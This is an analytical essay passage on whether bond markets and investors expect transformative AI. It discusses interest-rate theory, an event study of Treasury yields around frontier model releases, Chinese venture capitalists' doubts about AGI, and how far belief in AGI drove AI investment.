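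The standard formula for the real interest rate (after inflation) is *r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*, where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how much people prefer steady consumption to a sudden increase. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *γ* is 1, *g* is 2 percent and nobody expects extinction, the rate is 3 percent. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as growth of 30 percent, which would raise the rate to 31 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent but there is a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction, the rate is 8 percent.

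Using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. In a January 2023 forum post, *AGI and the EMH*, they had argued that because real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, either transformative AI was far off or the market was wrong. Microsoft was making its $10 billion investment that month. Bond investors apparently did not expect transformative AI, and Microsoft's forecast of its return did not require it.

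It has since become less clear that expecting AGI would raise interest rates much. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes a model by Caleb Maresca in which AGI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safest interest rates fall almost to zero. Wachter and Wachter expect faster growth to raise the safe rate by only about half a percentage point, because people would also become much less certain about the future. If they are right, low rates are weak evidence that the market does not expect AGI.

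*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looked instead at how the bond market reacts to new AI models. For the latest version, from July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi measured US government bond yields for 30 trading days before and after each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

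Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates for comparison, with the same number in each year. For ten-year bonds, random dates rarely produced such an extreme change. After a correction for testing many kinds of bonds, the probability of such a result arising by chance was about 4 percent for a window of 15 trading days on each side and 13 percent for the full 30 days. Another test, which shifts the yields in time, gave 8 and 15 percent. This evidence is respectable but far from conclusive.

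They also used Metaculus, a forecasting site, to judge what each release had revealed. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier after 17 of the releases and later after the other 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17 that made progress look faster.

The fall in yields is odd because, in the simple theory, good news about AI should raise them. Taken at face value, the fall implies that the average release either lowered investors' forecasts of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in forecast growth would total about 1.5 points a year, which is hard to believe.

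Economists have proposed several other explanations. AI might enrich people who own shares while making the buyers of safe bonds poorer. The newly rich might save more and push up the price of bonds. Or AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, which is the explanation The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favors. According to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of models whose weights anyone could download. Factors other than AI also affect interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite a Federal Reserve governor's argument that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing them down.

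Andrews and Farboodi reasonably conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but they use the term for any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards. Their results would therefore also fit investors who expect a general-purpose technology like electricity. The study also can't entirely separate the labs' influence from the advocates', because the open letter calling for a pause falls inside the window around GPT-4's release. However, no single event produced the overall result, and investors were probably paying more attention to the models than to the letter.

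### China's reluctant investors

Chinese investors could use the same models and read the same news, but for years they invested far less in AGI. According to ChinaTalk, Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent venture capitalist, called people who believed in AGI "delusional" and saw no point in dealing with China's generative AI startups. In February 2025, about a year later, he said DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

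ChatGPT had not persuaded him, even though it surprised most people much more. He needed to see a Chinese company do it. The word "almost" also makes it unclear how much he changed his mind.

The founders of China's AI labs believed in AGI. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained that venture capitalists wanted quick returns and hesitated to back real innovation. His own hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, so he did not have to convince them. In early 2025, no other major Chinese AI startup was worth more than $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was worth $300 billion and Anthropic $61.5 billion.

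China therefore gives some idea of what happens when founders believe in AGI and investors mostly don't. The labs still existed, and one of them surprised people around the world, but they had much less money. Doubts about AGI explain only part of the funding gap, because Chinese venture capital was also struggling for other reasons and the government's earlier crackdown on technology companies had discouraged risk-taking.

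By early 2025, large companies were beginning to accept that AGI could be profitable. That February, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on all capital projects in the previous decade. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was the company's ultimate goal. He reasoned that AGI could do more than 80 percent of what people can do, and that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. On his assumptions, with world output at $100 trillion, that industry could be worth as much as $40 trillion a year.

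People can do this calculation without having read Bostrom. Unlike the decisive prize, an industry worth $40 trillion could support many profitable companies, and Wu's argument does not require Alibaba to reach AGI first.

### Where belief in AGI made a difference

| Money | Did it depend on belief in AGI? | Did it depend on advocates? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2014 | No, but belief helped Google win over Hassabis | Indirectly, through DeepMind's early funding |
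| OpenAI's first for-profit investors, by March 2019 | Probably | Partly, since advocates had helped inspire the lab |
| Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, 2019 to 2023 | Probably not | Indirectly, through the founders and donors |
| Anthropic's early rounds, 2021 and 2022 | Mostly | Yes |
| Data centers, to 2026 | Mostly not, with Meta a possible exception | Little |
| Anthropic's share sale, 2026 | Unclear | Little, apart from the company's origins |
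| Chinese labs, to early 2025 | Yes for some founders, no for most investors | No clear sign |

Advocates mattered most early on, when investments were smallest. The investments that seem to have required a belief in AGI totaled perhaps one or two billion dollars, while the five technology companies were due to spend $755 billion in 2026 alone. But early money can matter far more than its size suggests, because it determines which companies exist when larger investors arrive. For example, Microsoft could not have invested in OpenAI in 2019 if nobody had paid the lab's researchers since 2015.

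Scott's email also shows how Microsoft could have reached a similar decision without OpenAI. He was frightened by Google's success with a language model in Search and Gmail, which did not depend on Musk's donations or Yudkowsky's essays. Microsoft would have had to respond by building its own systems, which Scott and Hood expected to be slow and risky, or by buying another company. Microsoft and Google would probably have ended up in a race over search engines and office software anyway. The race might have started a few years later, since neither company was in a hurry to release a chatbot, and their executives would have had less reason to tell governments that the winner might control the future.
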